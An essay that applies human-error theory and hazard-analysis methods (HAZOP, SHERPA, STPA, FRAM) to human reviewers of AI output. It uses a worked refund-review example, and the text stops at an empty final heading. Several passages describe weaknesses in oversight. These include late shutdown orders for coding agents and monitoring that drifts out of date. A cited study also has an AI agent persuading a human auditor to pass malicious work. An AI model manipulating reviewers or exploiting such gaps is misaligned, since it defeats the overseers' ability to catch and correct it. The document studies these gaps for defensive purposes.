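# Hazard analysis of human error in AI oversight

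## What a human reviewer of AI does, and the vocabulary of error

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means giving a person the job of checking what an AI system does and the power to correct or stop it. A radiologist reads a head scan on which software has already marked a suspected bleed. A programmer approves the commands that a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little supervision, is about to execute. An operator in a control centre guides a driverless taxi past a blocked junction. In each case, somebody deployed the system on the condition that a person would look at what it did. Safety therefore depends partly on how well that person does the checking, which can go wrong like any other work.

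Researchers have not settled on one definition of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. The paper measures effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) treats oversight as a capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene, which a person can have without using. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes it as mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. The first account is the most useful for analysing failure because, by its measure, someone who holds the title of overseer but prevents no harm is not overseeing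 effectively.

A reviewer is the person whose task is to check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. The term does not imply that the checking works. The review workflow is the sequence of steps in which an AI output reaches the reviewer, is judged, and then takes effect or is stopped.

### Before, during and after

A reviewer can approve an action before it happens, monitor it while it happens, or audit it afterwards. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes approving from monitoring by what happens when the person does nothing. The process yields no decision without an approver's contribution. Under monitoring, the system acts by default, and the person can prevent, change or override the result. Older scales of automation overlook this difference. One well-known scale places waiting for human approval only one level below giving the human a short time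 to veto, even though a reviewer who falls asleep stops the work in the first case and lets it continue in the second.

An auditor reads logs or samples past decisions, perhaps weekly, and can change the system's settings or have its developers retrain it, but the decisions already made stand. A review happens before decisions take effect, even if that is days after the system makes them. For example, an office might hold back a week's decisions until an official has gone through the batch.

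The literature does not apply its terms consistently to these positions. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for what people do before or during an operation and "oversight" for review afterwards or at the level of policy. According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), "oversight" in its narrower sense usually means staff watching a system while it runs. Two organisations can therefore both promise human oversight but mean work done at different times, so stating the position is safer.

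One person often holds several oversight roles. Baum and Laux give the example of an automated car whose driver must confirm each lane change, can override the choice of route, and cannot intervene in emergency braking because it happens too quickly. The driver can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

### A review in seven steps

"Check the output" is too coarse a description for anyone who wants to find out how checking fails. Gaube and colleagues divide the work into a loop: overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the effects of what they did. A finer division into seven steps makes it easier to say where a failure began. One of their own examples, a tool that examines head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability, can illustrate it:

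1. **Notice the item.** The radiologist becomes aware that a scan needs attention.
2. **Identify it.** She establishes which patient and which examination she is looking at.
3. **Gather evidence.** She opens the images themselves, earlier scans and the clinical notes, and does not stop at the software's score.
4. **Compare.** She sets the software's finding against what she has seen.
5. **Decide.** She accepts the finding, changes it or rejects it.
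6. **Act.** She enters the correction in the right patient's report while there is still time for it to matter.
7. **Confirm the effect.** She makes sure that the corrected report has replaced the original and reached the treating doctor.

How much each step matters depends on the reviewer's position. Noticing takes an approver almost no effort because a prompt interrupts the work, whereas a monitor may have to notice one event in several quiet hours. An auditor can act only on future cases. The seventh step is easy to leave out of a job description, but if a rejection never reaches the system, the result for the patient is the same as if the reviewer had approved.

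Several steps also depend on things the reviewer cannot supply. According to Gaube and colleagues, relevant information must be available, noticeable and open to correct interpretation, the overseer must have the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention must be feasible in the circumstances. A reviewer can perform the first five steps perfectly and still not have permission to carry out the sixth.

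### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Much of the vocabulary of human error comes from the psychologist James Reason, who in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* sorts errors by intention. If the plan was sound but the action departed from it, the error is a slip (a failure of execution) or a lapse (a failure of memory). If the action went as planned but the plan was wrong, the error is a mistake. A physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. One who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney trouble has made a rule-based mistake, and a junior doctor who does not know that such patients need an adjustment has made a knowledge-based one. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes all of these from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule or procedure, usually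 well-meaning and made to get the job done.

Reviewers can commit slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. Pressing "approve" while meaning "reject" is a slip. Taking a phone call halfway through a file and resuming a page too far on is a lapse. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. That rule usually works, but relying on it when the tests do not cover the fault is a rule-based mistake. An official who signs four hundred cases unopened because the queue has to be empty by Friday commits a violation.

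The official's behaviour is also commonly called rubber-stamping, which means approving something without doing the inspection that the approval certifies. It need not be deliberate. Reason's general rule is that when people are short of attention or knowledge, they default to a response that is frequent and familiar in that setting. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route where he normally drove a single-decker, and six people died. He told the inquest that he had not had it in mind that he was driving a double-decker. Reason attributes about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips to such intrusions of habit. For a reviewer who has approved the last two hundred items, the habitual response is to approve the next one.

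Approvals given without reading the output may therefore include both violations and slips, which need different remedies. According to HSE, training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, but better design makes them less likely. Training in good procedures is the main protection against mistakes. Reducing violations requires workable rules, staff who understand the reasons for them, and a better chance of detection. HSE also cautions that an error will not always fit a single category.

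Reason's account of why inspectors miss defects applies to AI reviewers with almost no change. Inspectors may miss a defect because they were interrupted before reaching it, because they were preoccupied, tired or in a hurry, because they did not expect a problem there, or because they found one defect and overlooked another next to it.

### The form of an error and its cause

Reason's categories describe the mental process behind an error. In *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, Bolton (2017) contrasts them with the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's 1993 scheme, which classifies errors only by how an action visibly departs from a plan. Hollnagel lists nine basic forms: starting too early or too late, finishing too early or too late, omitting an action, jumping ahead, going back, repeating an action, and doing something that was not in the plan.

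The error form is what an observer could see go wrong, and the error cause is why it went wrong. An approval that arrives after the payment has left the bank has the form "late", and its cause might be fatigue, a misleading display or a gap in the rota. One cause can also produce different forms, as when an interruption leads one person to skip a step and another to do it twice. An analyst can work out possible forms from the workflow alone, before anyone has used the system, but needs some knowledge of the people and the conditions to identify causes. Bolton points out that neither scheme locates where in a task the error begins. He proposes classifying errors by where a person diverges from a model of the task, and the seven steps are a crude model of that kind.

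Two forms of error matter especially in review. A timing error is a review action that comes too early, too late or after the matter is settled. A wrong-object error is an otherwise correct check or action applied to the wrong person, file, case or system. One cause is what Bolton, following Reason, calls perceptual confusion, where the wrong target resembles the right one.

Classifying a reviewer's errors by their visible form has a weakness, because gathering evidence, comparing and deciding leave few traces. Rubber-stamping can therefore be almost invisible to the people who most need to find it. For example, a log that records an approval at 10:04 looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the file, unless it also records what she opened and for how long.

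Some specialists dislike the phrase "human error". Read and colleagues (2021), in *State of Science*, warn that its simplicity may have unintended consequences for safety and justice. Reason's own evidence partly supports them. In British studies of trains that passed signals at danger, a very large share of the cases occurred at relatively few signals, which suggests poorly placed signals more than careless drivers. "Deviation" carries less blame because it means any way of performing a step other than as the design intends, and leaves open whether the person or the design was at fault.

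### Automation bias, complacency and two meanings of "omission"

Unlike these terms, automation bias is specific to people who work with machines that give advice. It is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for evidence. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that it can persist even when contradictory and more accurate information is available. It produces automation commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and automation omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it.

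Complacency is closely related to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found it when people handle several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Roughly, complacency concerns how little a person looks at the automation, and automation bias concerns how much weight they give its advice in a decision. Researchers disagree about whether the two are separate. Parasuraman and Manzey see them as overlapping phenomena that both centre on attention, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. The seven steps give some reason to distinguish them, because a complacent reviewer may never gather the evidence, while a biased one may have it on the screen and still defer to the machine.

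Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. If they are right, automation bias is unlike an ordinary mistake, for which HSE would prescribe training, and warning reviewers to "check carefully" will do little to prevent it.

The word "omission" has two meanings here. In human reliability work, the branch of engineering that estimates how often people fail at safety tasks, an omission is a skipped step, which HSE describes as forgetting or missing out a key step. In automation-bias research, it is a problem that a person misses when the aid does not flag it. Suppose the scan software marks nothing, and the radiologist goes through every image but overlooks the bleed because nothing drew her eye to it. She has made an automation omission error without skipping a step. If the software flags a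 bleed and she never opens the scan, she has made an omission only in the human reliability sense. If the software misses a bleed and she leaves the scan unopened because nothing was marked, both definitions apply.

"Omitted check" is a clearer name for a review step that nobody carries out, and "automation omission error" can keep its research meaning. "Commission" also has two meanings. HSE uses it for an action such as using the wrong control, while automation-bias researchers use it for following bad advice.

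### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument that such errors are inherent in the job is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate. The operator's remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

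People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The traditional remedy, making the operator keep a log, fails because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is just as hard because skills decay without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one, just when a faulty plant demands more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process, which manual operators used to get by coming into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift.

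Bainbridge called monitoring an automated system "an impossible task" for the operator. The owners installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to verify that it is doing the job well. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can follow its decisions in real time, and the monitor can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

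Some thirty years later, the review *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Mitchell and colleagues now apply the argument to AI agents, whose users face so many permission prompts that they develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Baum and Laux make the related point that moving people from approving to monitoring does not reduce the demands on them and may make effective oversight harder.

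Bainbridge's analysis does not fit every reviewer equally well. The point about speed assumed decisions that designers could specify completely, and a radiologist may know things about a patient that the software does not. An approver may receive prompts all day and only rarely see one that deserves a refusal, so the half-hour figure for watching a quiet dial should not carry over unchanged. The warning against giving a person whatever task is left and assuming that the person can do it still applies. HSE lists the same assumption among the common pitfalls of safety management, that an operator will always be present, detect the problem and immediately take the right action.

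HSE also calls human failure "normal and predictable", and expects companies to identify significant potential errors in their risk assessments as rigorously as they treat the technical aspects. Engineers in the process industry have long done this for equipment by taking a design step by step and applying prompts such as NO or LATE to each step. If human review of AI also fails in a limited number of predictable ways, the people who deploy an AI system may be able to list those ways and design against them before deployment.

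## How a guideword analysis of a review task works

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a small team meets repeatedly to go through a design piece by piece and work out how each piece could depart from what the designers intended. The method began in the Heavy Organic Chemicals Division of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company. In 1963, three people there spent three days a week for four months on the design of a new phenol plant. They started with critical examination, a technique for finding alternatives to each feature of a design, and later switched to looking for deviations. A one-week course teaching the method to outsiders filled up in 1974, shortly after an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people. By 1983, the method was a normal part of chemical engineering degrees in Britain.

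The team first divides the plant into nodes, which are sections small enough that the purpose of each fits in one sentence, called the design intent. For a cooling pipe it might be "carry 50 litres of cold water a minute to the reactor jacket". The leader then combines a parameter, such as flow or temperature, with a guideword from a fixed list. NO and flow give "no flow", MORE and temperature give "water too warm", and REVERSE and flow give water running back towards the pump. Each pair is a possible deviation, and the team drops the pairs that make no sense.

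For every credible deviation, the team writes down its causes, its consequences and the existing safeguards. For example, a blocked filter could stop the flow, the reactor could then overheat, and a temperature alarm might warn the operator in time. If the team thinks the alarm is not enough, it records an action, such as fitting a second pump, and names the person responsible. WorkSafe WA's *Human factors in the HAZOP process* (2024), an information sheet from Western Australia's safety regulator, describes the result as a set of hazards and a list of actions to mitigate them. Teams do not have to estimate how often the filter blocks, though some rank the risks afterwards.

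Seven guidewords are standard. NO means none of the intent happens. MORE and LESS mean an increase or decrease in quantity. AS WELL AS means something extra happens, and PART OF means only some of the intent happens. REVERSE means the opposite happens, and OTHER THAN means something else happens instead. Analysts add EARLY and LATE for tasks in which timing matters.

A HAZOP of a medium-sized chemical plant, with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, takes some 40 meetings. The leader should know the type of plant but come from outside the design team, and the team should include someone who operates the equipment. IEC 61882, the international standard for the method, warns that sessions must not run too long because success depends strongly on the members' alertness and concentration. A tired team will make errors of its own. WorkSafe WA's sheet similarly states that the individuals,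 the job and the organisation all influence how well a HAZOP goes.

### From pipes to people

Engineers later extended HAZOP from flowing liquids to operating procedures, and then to administrative work, software and medical devices. In a procedure, a step replaces the section of pipe, and the person's action replaces the flow. Specialists call this version human HAZOP or human error HAZOP.

In an invented example, an online retailer uses an AI system to read customers' complaints and draft refund decisions. A reviewer approves, changes or rejects each draft, and the retailer sends the approved payments every evening. One step in the reviewer's task is to open the order record. For this step, the guideword NO gives "does not open the record", OTHER THAN gives "opens a different customer's record", and LATE gives "opens the record after approving the draft".

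The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), which David Embrey presented in 1986, replaces the general guidewords with a separate list of errors for each kind of step. *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, by Harris, Stanton and colleagues, sets out the procedure. The analyst breaks the task down until each subtask is a single piece of behaviour, assigns each subtask to one of five categories, and goes through the errors listed for that category. For each credible error, the analyst records the consequence and any later step at which the person could still recover. The analyst then rates the error's probability and criticality as low, medium or high, and suggests possible remedies.

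| Kind of step | SHERPA's error modes | Example in refund review |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Too long or too short; mistimed; wrong direction; too little or too much; misaligned; right action on wrong object; wrong action on right object; wrong action on wrong object; omitted; incomplete | Approves the next draft in the list by mistake |
| Checking | Omitted; incomplete; mistimed; right check on wrong object; wrong check on right object; wrong check on wrong object | Checks the amount against an older order |
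| Retrieval | Information not obtained; wrong information; incomplete information | Reads the AI's summary and never opens the order |
| Communication | Not communicated; wrong information; incomplete information | Rejects a draft without giving the reason |
| Selection | Omitted; wrong selection | Chooses "full refund" where policy allows half |

SHERPA's checking category covers checks that people skip, cut short, mistime or apply to the wrong thing. It has no mode for a reviewer who makes the right check on the right object, sees the evidence and still reaches the wrong verdict. This gap matters for the review of AI because a person with automation bias may make that error. An analyst could put the error under selection, but only by treating the verdict as a separate step.

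Hollnagel's later method, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) of 1998, groups the visible forms of error under eight headings: timing, duration, sequence, object, force, direction, distance and speed. Most of them apply to desk work. The refund reviewer can approve after the evening's payments have gone out (timing), spend four seconds on a file that needs two minutes (duration), decide before reading (sequence), work on the wrong customer's case (object), send a draft to "approve" instead of "reject" (direction) or click through a batch too fast (speed). Distance could stand for a correction that overshoots the right amount, while force has no obvious use at a keyboard.

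Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from a different idea of how accidents happen. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, treats safety as a problem of control. On this view, accidents happen when the people and machines that steer a process fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not anything has broken. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the controllers, the commands each one gives and the feedback each one receives. Every command can be unsafe in four ways, which the refund reviewer's power to reject a draft illustrates:

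- **Not given.** The reviewer does not reject a fraudulent claim.
- **Given wrongly.** She rejects a valid one.
- **Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** She rejects the claim after the money has gone.
- **Stopped too soon or applied too long.** She freezes a suspicious account and lifts the freeze before the investigation ends, or forgets to lift it at all.

The analysts then look for scenarios that would explain each unsafe command. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), when the controller is a person, analysts usually consider a mental model that does not match how the system behaves, faults in procedures or instructions, and missing, delayed or unclear feedback.

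HAZOP and STPA differ most where a person does what the design intends. Suppose the retailer's rules let the reviewer approve refunds under £20 without opening the order, and fraudsters learn to split large claims into small ones. The reviewer is following the rules, so a hurried HAZOP team looking for deviations could miss the step. An STPA team starts from the loss, money paid to fraudsters, and asks which commands would allow it.

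### The guidewords applied to a review

Nine guidewords and the seven steps of a review give 63 combinations:

| | Notice | Identify | Gather evidence | Compare | Decide | Act | Confirm effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NO** | Never sees the item | Does not check whose case it is | Opens no evidence | Has the evidence but never sets it against the output | Leaves the item undecided | Never enters the decision | Never checks that it took effect |
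| **LESS** | Sees fewer alerts than the system raised | Relies on a surname | Skims | Compares only the headline figure | Accepts weaker proof than policy requires | Corrects by too little | Checks too few cases |
| **MORE** | Treats every item as urgent | Repeats checks already made | Reads far more than the case needs | Pursues trivial differences | Demands more proof than policy requires | Corrects by too much, or twice | Keeps rechecking while the queue grows |
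| **AS WELL AS** | A second alert competes for attention | Has another case open too | Reads the AI's explanation along with the evidence | Carries over facts from the last case | Also weighs the backlog | Also changes an entry that was right | Old and corrected versions both go out |
| **PART OF** | Sees the item but not its warning flag | Right person, order number unchecked | Opens one of two documents | Checks the amount but not eligibility | Settles one of two questions | Saves the correction but does not send it | Checks the screen but not the payment system |
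| **REVERSE** | Takes a flag to mean "cleared" | Swaps the two parties | Looks only for reasons to agree | Reads a mismatch as a match | Approves what should fail | Presses "approve", meaning "reject" | Takes an error message for a success |
| **OTHER THAN** | Attends to a different item | Picks someone with a similar name | Opens the wrong file | Applies last year's policy | Answers a different question | Enters the decision in the wrong case | Checks the status of another case |
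| **EARLY** | Opens the item before the AI has finished | Assumes who it is before the record loads | Reads before the last document arrives | Compares with half the evidence | Decides before comparing | Acts before a required second signature | Checks before the update has run |
| **LATE** | Sees it after it took effect | Discovers the mix-up after deciding | Opens the file after deciding | Compares after approving | Decides after the deadline | Rejects after payment | Finds the failure after the harm |

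A team would cross out many of these for a particular job. LESS and PART OF overlap, and a long argument about which one applies to a half-read file would waste meeting time. The guidewords are meant to make people think of deviations, whichever cell each one is recorded in.

The meaning of some combinations depends on how the review fits into the wider system. A reviewer who "leaves the item undecided" delays the customer if a refund needs approval before payment, but lets the refund go through if the system pays unless somebody objects. The team cannot interpret any of the LATE row until it knows when an output takes effect, and people in the meeting may find they disagree about that.

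The MORE row covers extra care, which leaves a reviewer with a fixed shift less time for the next case. She may spend six minutes on a trivial difference and then approve the following four drafts without reading them. The row is easy to skip because extra care sounds harmless.

Analysts should not rank the deviations by how often each appears in the records. Comparing and deciding leave few traces, so those two columns would look safest only because they have little data.

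### One row, filled in

For the refund reviewer, a complete worksheet row for NO at the third step might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Step 3, gather evidence |
| Design intent | The reviewer opens the order record and the customer's message for every draft before deciding |
| Guideword and parameter | NO + evidence |
| Deviation | The reviewer approves from the AI's summary and opens neither document |
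| Causes | The target is 300 drafts in a seven-hour shift, or 84 seconds each, and a full check takes two minutes. The documents are in a separate program. The summary looks complete, and nearly all earlier drafts were right |
| Consequences | Wrong drafts take effect. Overpayments leave that evening, and some customers with valid claims get a refusal |
| Existing safeguards | Customers can appeal. An auditor checks one approved refund in 100 each month. A second reviewer signs refunds above £500 |
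| Are they enough? | No. Few customers report an overpayment, the audit comes after the money has gone, and the second reviewer sees the same summary with a colleague's approval on it |
| Actions | Cut the target to 200 drafts a shift, or add staff. Show the order record beside the draft. Log whether the reviewer opened it and for how long. Let reviewers hold a draft past the evening payments |
| Owner and deadline | Head of refunds, before launch |
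| Reopen this row if | The model, the summary, the target or the refund policy changes |

In SHERPA's terms, a reviewer's failure to open the evidence is a retrieval error, "information not obtained". The error has no good recovery point because the next step, comparing, depends on that evidence.

The most useful entry is the time calculation under "Causes". Checking 300 drafts properly would take ten hours, but the shift lasts seven, so reminding reviewers to be careful won't solve the problem. The team can discover this by timing the checks before the retailer hires anyone. The deviation then looks like something the staffing plan requires. Checking 200 drafts would take six hours and forty minutes, which is possible but leaves little slack.

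The original arrangement is an example of what *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls "fictional human oversight", which is supervision in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. The paper recommends replacing claims about a human in the loop with explicit tests of reviewing power. Multiplying the number of cases by the time a check takes is one such test, and it takes very little effort. The paper also recommends monitoring the quality of overrides, the rate at which reviewers escalate cases, and whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. Those measures would show whether the actions in the row had worked.

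Another cell in the same worksheet would lead to different remedies. If the reviewer rejects the right claim but enters the rejection in the wrong case, she may have read everything carefully. The likely causes are two open windows and a list that moves when a new draft arrives. A lower target would help a little, but a screen that repeats the customer's name and order number next to the button would probably help more.

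### Do the predictions come true?

Harris and colleagues tested SHERPA on the task of landing an airliner. Eight engineering graduates with no expertise in aviation or human factors learned the method on other tasks. They then predicted the errors pilots could make during an automatic approach and landing at New Orleans, and did so again four weeks later. Separately, 46 pilots from three British airlines answered a questionnaire about errors they had made, or knew a colleague had made, in that type of aircraft.

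The pilots reported 57 kinds of error. The analysts as a group predicted 52 of them, along with four that no pilot reported. Of the pilots who replied, 78.3 per cent had at some time turned the heading knob when they meant to turn the speed knob, a wrong-object error that appears in SHERPA's list. One in five had forgotten the landing gear until somebody reminded them.

The paper scores the predictions with a sensitivity index, which averages the share of real errors that the analyst predicted and the share of non-errors that the analyst left out:

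S = ½ × [H / (H + M) + 1 − F / (F + C)]

Here H is the number of hits, M of misses, F of false alarms and C of correct rejections. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect analyst would score 1. The group's 52 hits, 5 misses, 4 false alarms and 179 correct rejections give 0.95, which the paper reports as about 0.9. Individual analysts did much worse, with scores from 0.58 to 0.76. They averaged 0.68 on the first attempt and 0.71 on the second, although the paper's text gives a figure of about 0.6. The correlation between each analyst's first and second attempts was about 0.7, which Harris and colleagues call moderate.

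The group score is somewhat suspect because the group has only four false alarms, while single analysts produced between 27 and 116 each. If a prediction counts when any one analyst makes it, pooling cannot remove false alarms. The researchers must have counted the pooled errors in some other way, perhaps by merging similar ones, so the 0.9 and the 0.7 don't measure the same thing. The questionnaire also favoured the method, because the researchers drew up much of it from the same task analysis that they gave to the analysts. Pilots could add errors of their own, but people tend to answer only the questions they are given.

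Other tests give similar but inconclusive results. Harris and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of six techniques that ranked SHERPA highest overall. *Validating TAFEI* found acceptable validity and retest reliability for a related tool, Task Analysis for Error Identification. In a 2009 paper, Stanton and co-workers compared SHERPA, human error HAZOP and a third general method with the Human Error Template (HET), a checklist designed for aviation. HET was the most accurate of the four. Pooling results from several analysts and several methods was more accurate than any of the other three methods alone, but not more accurate than HET. Some of the same researchers had developed HET, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. Still, a list written for one kind of work plausibly does better there than a general list, which is a reason to write guideword tables specifically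 for review.

All these studies concern people who operate devices, and none tested predictions about people who judge a machine's output. A turned knob is visible and a pilot remembers turning it, but a reviewer who wrongly agreed with an AI system may never find out, so she could not report the error on a questionnaire. The evidence supports using such lists to collect candidate errors, preferably with several analysts who work separately before pooling their results. It does not support using the lists to estimate how often reviewers will make each error.

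### HAZOP, STPA and interactions between parts

Leveson argues that HAZOP and other older tools miss accidents in which every component works as designed. One of her examples is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. As pressure rose in a reactor, an automatic system closed the route to the flare, as designed, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas that was raising the pressure.

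Leveson bases a direct comparison of methods on a 2022 study of a carbon dioxide removal unit at a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team had analysed the unit before it started up and produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The team had missed the need to cut off the seal gas supply when the methanator, another part of the process, tripped. A separate team, which didn't know about the fire, then applied STPA to the design information from before start-up. It identified the causes and the corrective actions with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

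This comparison is good evidence that STPA can find something a competent HAZOP team overlooked, but weak evidence about which method finds more. The unit had already had an accident that its HAZOP missed, so the comparison was bound to count against HAZOP on that point. A fair test would need a sample of plants. Leveson, who devised STPA, also says that very few scientific comparisons exist, that the STPA teams in many of them lacked experience, and that the process industry needs more such comparisons. Both methods found ordinary physical problems such as blocked valves.

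The HAZOP at the fertiliser plant neglected missing feedback, operators' wrong assumptions about the automation, and designers' untested assumptions about how operators would behave, all of which are familiar problems in the review of AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered HAZOP for a study of coding agents inside an AI company. They rejected it on the grounds that it assumes well-defined nodes with a clear design intent and does not suit a situation in which part of the system may work against its controllers.

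That reason is sound for the company as a whole, but a single reviewer's task suits guidewords better because its steps have an order and each has a purpose that somebody can write down. Guidewords can even help find some interactions. Carlucci and colleagues describe "rationale-anchored review", in which a human reads an AI agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code, then confirms what the agent meant to do without judging the code independently. They stress that this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. An analyst can find the same problem by applying the guideword AS WELL AS to the step of gathering evidence.

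Guidewords would probably not find what the paper calls correlated control drift, because the worksheet deals with one step at a time. Over some months, a company grants more exceptions to its permissions, retires monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leaves its review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each change is reasonable on its own, but all of them weaken control. Carlucci and colleagues found this pattern with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variation in one activity affects others. It makes sense to use guidewords on the reviewer's task, and STPA or FRAM on the organisation that sets her targets, chooses the model and decides what she sees.

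### Does error analysis blame the operator?

Managers who read a worksheet full of entries that begin "the reviewer fails to" may conclude that they need better reviewers. Read and colleagues, who warned about the phrase "human error", accept that research on human error has been useful but argue that the field must move beyond individual error to the failure of whole systems.

Defenders of the method can point to the remedies that analysts write in the last column. For a pilot who sets the speed with the heading knob, Harris and colleagues' sample worksheet lists clearer labels and more space between the controls. If nearly four in five pilots have turned the wrong knob, the fault is probably not theirs. Stanton and Baber go further in *Error by design* and use SHERPA to predict "designer error", with a vending machine as the test case. Circumstances also help explain why the Moerdijk operators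 increased the heat when the reactor was already too hot. Leveson notes that nobody had trained them to start up the plant, that they expected alarms and pressure swings during start-up, and that no display showed how fast the temperature was rising.

The reply holds only if teams fill in the column of causes honestly. It is easy to write "inattention" as the cause and "more training" as the action. One workable rule is to accept no cause that merely restates the deviation. Under this rule, a team would reject "she was careless" as the reason a reviewer did not read the file, but accept "the file takes two minutes and she has 84 seconds", which describes something that can be changed.

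Blame also makes the analysis less accurate, because the people who know about deviations stop talking about them. Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, an article by the consultant Dominic Furniss, describes a research project in intensive care, where nurses sometimes gave medicines without a prescription in urgent cases when no doctor was available. The researchers thought of a design that would let a nurse record this and alert a doctor at once. The nurses said that the design could never go into the system, and that managers would try to stamp out the practice if they heard of it. A team working only from the hospital's rules would have missed the practice.

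### When the AI system keeps changing

HAZOP suits designs that are complete and unlikely to change much, but AI products are often incomplete and likely to change. In *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) write that any analysis of a system that keeps learning will be "quickly outdated". They add that reviewers also change as they come to trust a system, reacting more slowly and taking control less often. A person whom the design places in the decision loop may therefore gradually drop out of it. Carlucci and colleagues describe a faster change, in which a company replaces its model overnight while its monitoring is still calibrated to the old one.

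Process plants have the same problem. Tests had once shown that the catalyst at Moerdijk would not react with ethylbenzene, a liquid used to warm the reactor. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests. Leveson recommends writing down the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watching for signs that one of them no longer holds. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, likewise expect analysts of AI systems to keep monitoring for new hazards after deployment.

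A change of model affects some columns of a worksheet more than others. The deviations depend on the steps of the review, so a reviewer can open the wrong file whichever model wrote the draft. Causes and safeguards go out of date sooner, because a new model may write more persuasive summaries or make rarer mistakes that are harder to spot, and a safeguard that caught the old mistakes may miss the new ones. The last field in the refund row exists for this reason. When the retailer changes its model, the team can keep the deviations and reconsider the rest, which is far less work than starting again. If the change alters the workflow, for example by letting the AI pay small refunds without approval, the old table no longer describes the job and the team has to build a new one.

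This reply covers announced changes, but a supplier may update a model without telling the customer, and reviewers' trust grows without any announcement. Only regular measurement of what reviewers do would detect these changes.

### What hazard analyses of AI have covered

Most published hazard analyses of AI systems use STPA and focus on the system around the reviewer. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a linear regression that predicts late-onset sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system and a text-to-image model. They found that STPA's main concepts needed only a few adaptations, and wrote a guideline for analysts with no training in system safety.

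In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) compiled prompts for finding causes of loss of control in a simple loop with one controller and one controlled process. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They say they have not fully dealt with controllers that combine a human and an AI. A reviewer who decides with an AI recommendation on the screen is arguably part of such a controller.

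Carlucci and colleagues come closer to analysing the reviewer. They reconstructed a generic company's use of coding agents from public documents, and one of the unsafe commands they identify is an order to shut down an agent that comes only after the agent has done harm. In their scenario, the order can be late even if the human acts quickly, because alerts wait about half an hour after an interaction ends before a person sees them, and a decision procedure can add further delay. Their FRAM model, however, combines human review, automated tests, AI review and deployment in a single function. They also caution that other analysts would plausibly have found different hazards in the same documents, and that they had no operational data to check their own against. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, includes a human auditor whom an AI agent persuades to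 pass malicious work, but treats the audit as one action.

AI systems have also begun to do some of the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest loss scenarios, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) gives a language model rules for conducting an STPA. After each major section, the model has to ask the engineer what to add, remove or explain further. The engineer is then reviewing AI output and can make the same errors as any other reviewer. For example, the engineer would make an automation omission error by failing to think of a hazard that the model left off its list.

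Human Reliability's article comes closest to analysing the individual reviewer's task. It extends SHERPA to work that people and AI share, and lists steps such as "operator reviews AI recommendation" and "operator confirms or overrides action". It also names likely failures, such as over-reliance and confusion about what the AI is doing at a given moment. But the review remains a single step, and the article contains no completed worksheet for it. None of these works divides that step into parts such as noticing, identifying and gathering evidence, and then examines how each part could go wrong.

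## Approving a coding agent's commands one at a time

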